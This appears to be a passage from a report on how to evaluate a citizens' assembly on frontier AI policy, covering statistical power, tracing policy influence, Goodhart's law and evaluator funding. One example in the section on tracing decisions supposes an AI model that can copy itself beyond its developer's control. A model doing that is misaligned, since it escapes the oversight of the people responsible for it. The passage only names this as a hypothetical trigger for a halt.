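The evaluators should survey members again after the ministry replies. CAST's *Using citizens assemblies to shape climate policy* (2025), a briefing from a British climate research centre, notes that bad experiences of climate assemblies can leave members more doubtful that assemblies influence policy. A questionnaire on the last afternoon, before the ministry has replied, would miss any doubt caused by the reply.

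### What a sample of 100 can show

The lottery can also serve as an experiment. Suppose 600 people accept the invitation. The organisers draw 100 as members, within the quotas, and pay the other 500 to answer the same surveys at home as a control group. If a fifth of the controls drop out, 400 remain. Because members were chosen at random, a large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the assembly.

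How large it has to be depends on the numbers. Suppose half of the controls support a legal power to order a slowdown, and the evaluators want to be able to detect a rise to 60 percent among members. With groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two percentages written as fractions, 0.5 and 0.6. *Statistical primer* (Hickey, Grant and colleagues, 2018) explains that the 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The calculation is 7.84 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 384 people in each group.

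With 100 people in each group, the evaluators could reliably detect only a shift of about 20 points or more, such as from 50 to 70 percent. Halving the shift they want to detect roughly quadruples the sample they need, so detecting a shift of five points would take about 1,560 people in each group.

The size of shift an assembly can detect also depends on the starting percentage. *Quality of Essential Medicines from Different Sources in Enugu and Anambra, Nigeria* used the same formula to plan a comparison of medicines and found that 97 samples per group were enough to distinguish 12.3 percent from 28.2 percent. An assembly of 100 could therefore detect a shift of about 16 points in a view that few people held at first, such as support for an immediate halt.

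The larger control group helps, and surveying a control costs much less than adding an assembly member. With 400 controls, the smallest detectable shift from 50 percent falls to about 15 points. But even an unlimited number of controls could not bring it below about 13, because the assembly would still have only 100 members.

Surveying people before the assembly also makes its effect easier to see. Opinions differ widely to begin with, and these differences tend to last. Someone who is alarmed in March will probably still be alarmed in June. If the evaluators know where each person started, they can compare each later answer with the one they would have expected from that person. A correlation of 0.7 between people's first and last answers would cut the necessary sample by about half.

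Discussion in shared groups makes the results less precise. Ten people at a table hear the same anecdotes and perhaps the same persuasive engineer, so their opinions tend to move together, and their answers contain less information than those of ten strangers. If just 5% of the variation in answers comes from which table people sat at, 100 members at tables of ten provide about as much information as 69 independent people. All 100 also hear the same speakers, so a different set of experts might have produced a different result. Running two assemblies of 50 with different experts would test this. Hickey and colleagues also suggest pooling small studies, which governments could do by asking the same questions at their assemblies.

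These limits are less serious because the plan doesn't count a change of opinion as success. The evaluators test every member's understanding, so they don't need a statistical test to learn whether this assembly understood the dispute. They need the controls to show that the assembly caused the improvement, but the improvement should be large. If 30 percent of the controls and 60 percent of the members can give two reasons on each side, about 40 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference. If the evaluators find no significant change of opinion, their report should say that the study could have missed a shift of ten points.

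### Tracing the decision

Pfeffer and his colleagues used the strictest method of tracing influence. For each of 488 recommendations, they asked what would have happened if the assembly had never met. They drew on about 400 documents and 76 interviews and surveys with experts. In France, one recommendation in three had an effect, though often in a weaker form. The other five assemblies had little or no effect. About 27 percent of all recommendations roughly matched existing policy, so governments could have accepted those without changing anything.

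A looser method can make an assembly look more successful. *Do Climate Assemblies Make a Difference?* (Griessler and Stack, 2025) compared France, Ireland, Germany and Scotland and found effects on policy in three of the four. At least one of those three must be Germany or Scotland, where Pfeffer found little or no effect. The studies probably differ in how strictly they defined an effect, so the ministry and the evaluators should agree on the method before either knows the result.

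The researchers evaluating the AI assembly would leave a dated record of the government's existing plans with a third party. Suppose the assembly makes 20 recommendations and the ministry announces that it has accepted 12. The record shows that nine of the 12 were already government plans, and interviews suggest that two others would have happened anyway because of a new treaty. The assembly then changed one decision, unless it also sped up or strengthened some of the existing plans, which Pfeffer counts as an effect.

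None of the recommendations in Pfeffer's study stopped something a government already planned to do. An assembly that wanted to slow AI development might have to stop such a plan, for example if the government was subsidising faster development.

A conditional recommendation is harder to trace. The assembly might say that a company must stop training a model if outside testers find that it can copy itself beyond the company's control. If testers find no such model within two years, nobody will know whether the government would have enforced the rule. The evaluators can still check whether the law includes the trigger, specifies who decides that it has occurred, and gives someone the power to order a halt. If the trigger does occur and the government ignores it, the evaluators should say so immediately rather than wait for the next scheduled report.

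Evaluators can check after one year whether the recommendations reached the bill, and after two years whether parliament passed it and anyone is enforcing it. Abelson and Gauvin (2006), in *Assessing the Impacts of Public Participation*, warn that effects on institutions can take many years. Waiting longer would probably catch more of them, but by then the advice might concern models that companies no longer use.

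Evaluators can identify some causes of failure in advance. Pfeffer and Newig, in *Citizens' Assemblies Can Lead to More Ambitious Climate Policy Decisions*, link the French assembly's success to firm promises from political leaders, a remit to draft legislation and several follow-up meetings. The German assembly had no formal ties to government or parliament, and it tried to influence post-election coalition talks but reported late. The evaluators should publish a short report on these conditions before the first session, while the ministry can still improve them.

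### When a measure becomes the target

People who know how an evaluator will judge them tend to aim for a high score. This is often called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975. Organisers who had seen the quiz could spend a weekend teaching its 20 answers. They could also hand out a sheet listing three reasons for each side, which members could copy into the survey without thinking about them.

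To prevent this, the evaluators could publish the goals and pass marks but not the questions, and draw the 20 questions at random from a bank of 100 once the organisers have fixed the programme. Observers could note whether members use the reasons they listed when someone at their table disagrees.

The ministry can also improve its score with little effort by accepting every recommendation "in principle" before the reply deadline. Organisers can help by steering members towards recommendations that require nothing new from the government. Evaluators would be able to detect this steering by comparing the recommendations with the record of the government's earlier plans. They should also count an acceptance as a reply only if it gives a date and names a responsible official.

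An evaluation that checks only a list of goals will also miss harms that are not on it. Volk and Schäfer, in *Evaluations in science communication*, advise evaluators to look for unwanted side effects as well as intended effects. In an assembly on frontier AI, they might find that some members sleep badly after hearing experts predict human extinction, or that lobbyists have contacted members at home. Both possibilities are reasons to interview members who leave early.

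### Who pays the evaluator

The ministry should fund the evaluation without choosing the evaluator. In Ireland, the prime minister's department funded the research on the citizens' assembly, but the Irish Research Council ran the competition for it. In Scotland, the government's own social research branch paid for the research. The OECD cites both as examples, but the Irish arrangement is better because the sponsor doesn't pick its own evaluators.

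An AI company shouldn't pay for the evaluation, even through a gift without conditions, because one of the questions is whether the assembly was independent of AI companies. A foundation that campaigns for a slowdown also has a conflict of interest, in the opposite direction. Using volunteers doesn't fully solve the problem either, as GM Nation? showed. The evaluation of GM Nation? cost 15 to 20 percent as much as the debate itself, which is a reasonable first guess at a budget.

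The research council should receive the full evaluation budget before the first session, including the money for the two-year check. A ministry that ignored its assembly would have little reason to pay someone to document that later. The contract should also let the evaluators publish without the ministry's consent.

Evaluators who are independent of the sponsor may still be biased in favor of citizens' assemblies. The OECD wants evaluators with expertise in deliberative democracy, and people who study assemblies for a living often believe in them. The oversight committee should therefore include someone who is not convinced of their value.

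Such arrangements are rare. The OECD reviewed past deliberative exercises in 2020 and found that 67 percent had relied on members' own reports and only 7 percent had been independently evaluated. Officials in Canada told Abelson and Gauvin that they lacked time, money, expertise and support from senior managers. A government that can't afford the whole plan should keep the record of its earlier plans and the written reply, which cost almost nothing.

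### A public lecture and an advocacy campaign

The same measures would be unfair to other kinds of engagement, because no ministry is expected to reply to a lecture and a campaign has no duty to represent the population.

| Measure | Citizens' assembly | Public lecture | Advocacy campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Reasons on both sides | Reasons on both sides, including the best objection to the speaker | Supporters can name the main demand |
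| Calibration | Yes | Yes | No, but evaluators check the campaign's factual claims |
| Fair process | Yes | Time for objections and questions | No |
| Independence from AI companies | Yes | The organisers say who paid | The campaign says who pays for it |
| Written reply | From the ministry | No | From the politicians it lobbies |
| Changed decision | Yes | No | Yes, as the main test |
| Action by the public | No | No | Letters, calls and votes |

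Organisers can easily add a control group to a lecture. If 400 people register, they can give the talk on two evenings a week apart and assign people to them at random. Everyone answers the questionnaire between the two evenings, when half have heard the talk and half have not. With 200 people in each group, the evaluators could detect a difference of about 14 percentage points from a baseline of 50 percent. This design would have solved one of the main problems with the figures from Nate Soares's event at Harvard.

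Volk and Schäfer recommend methods that suit the format and don't spoil the event, so five quiz questions and asking listeners for one reason on each side would be enough. A second questionnaire a month later would show what they remembered. The lecture would fail if listeners became more confident without knowing more, or learned reasons only for the speaker's side.

For a campaign, the evaluators should count what people do, and few people act. Suppose 2 percent of those who receive one email write to their representative, and the campaign hopes a new message will raise this to 3 percent. By the same formula, it would have to send each message to about 3,800 people chosen at random to detect that increase. An organisation with a large mailing list can easily do this, but an assembly cannot.

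Campaigners should trace decisions as strictly as the ministry's evaluators do, starting from what legislators said before the campaign. They should also look for backlash. If letters from one party's voters doubled while the other party turned against the bill, the campaign would look successful by letter count even if the bill had lost votes.
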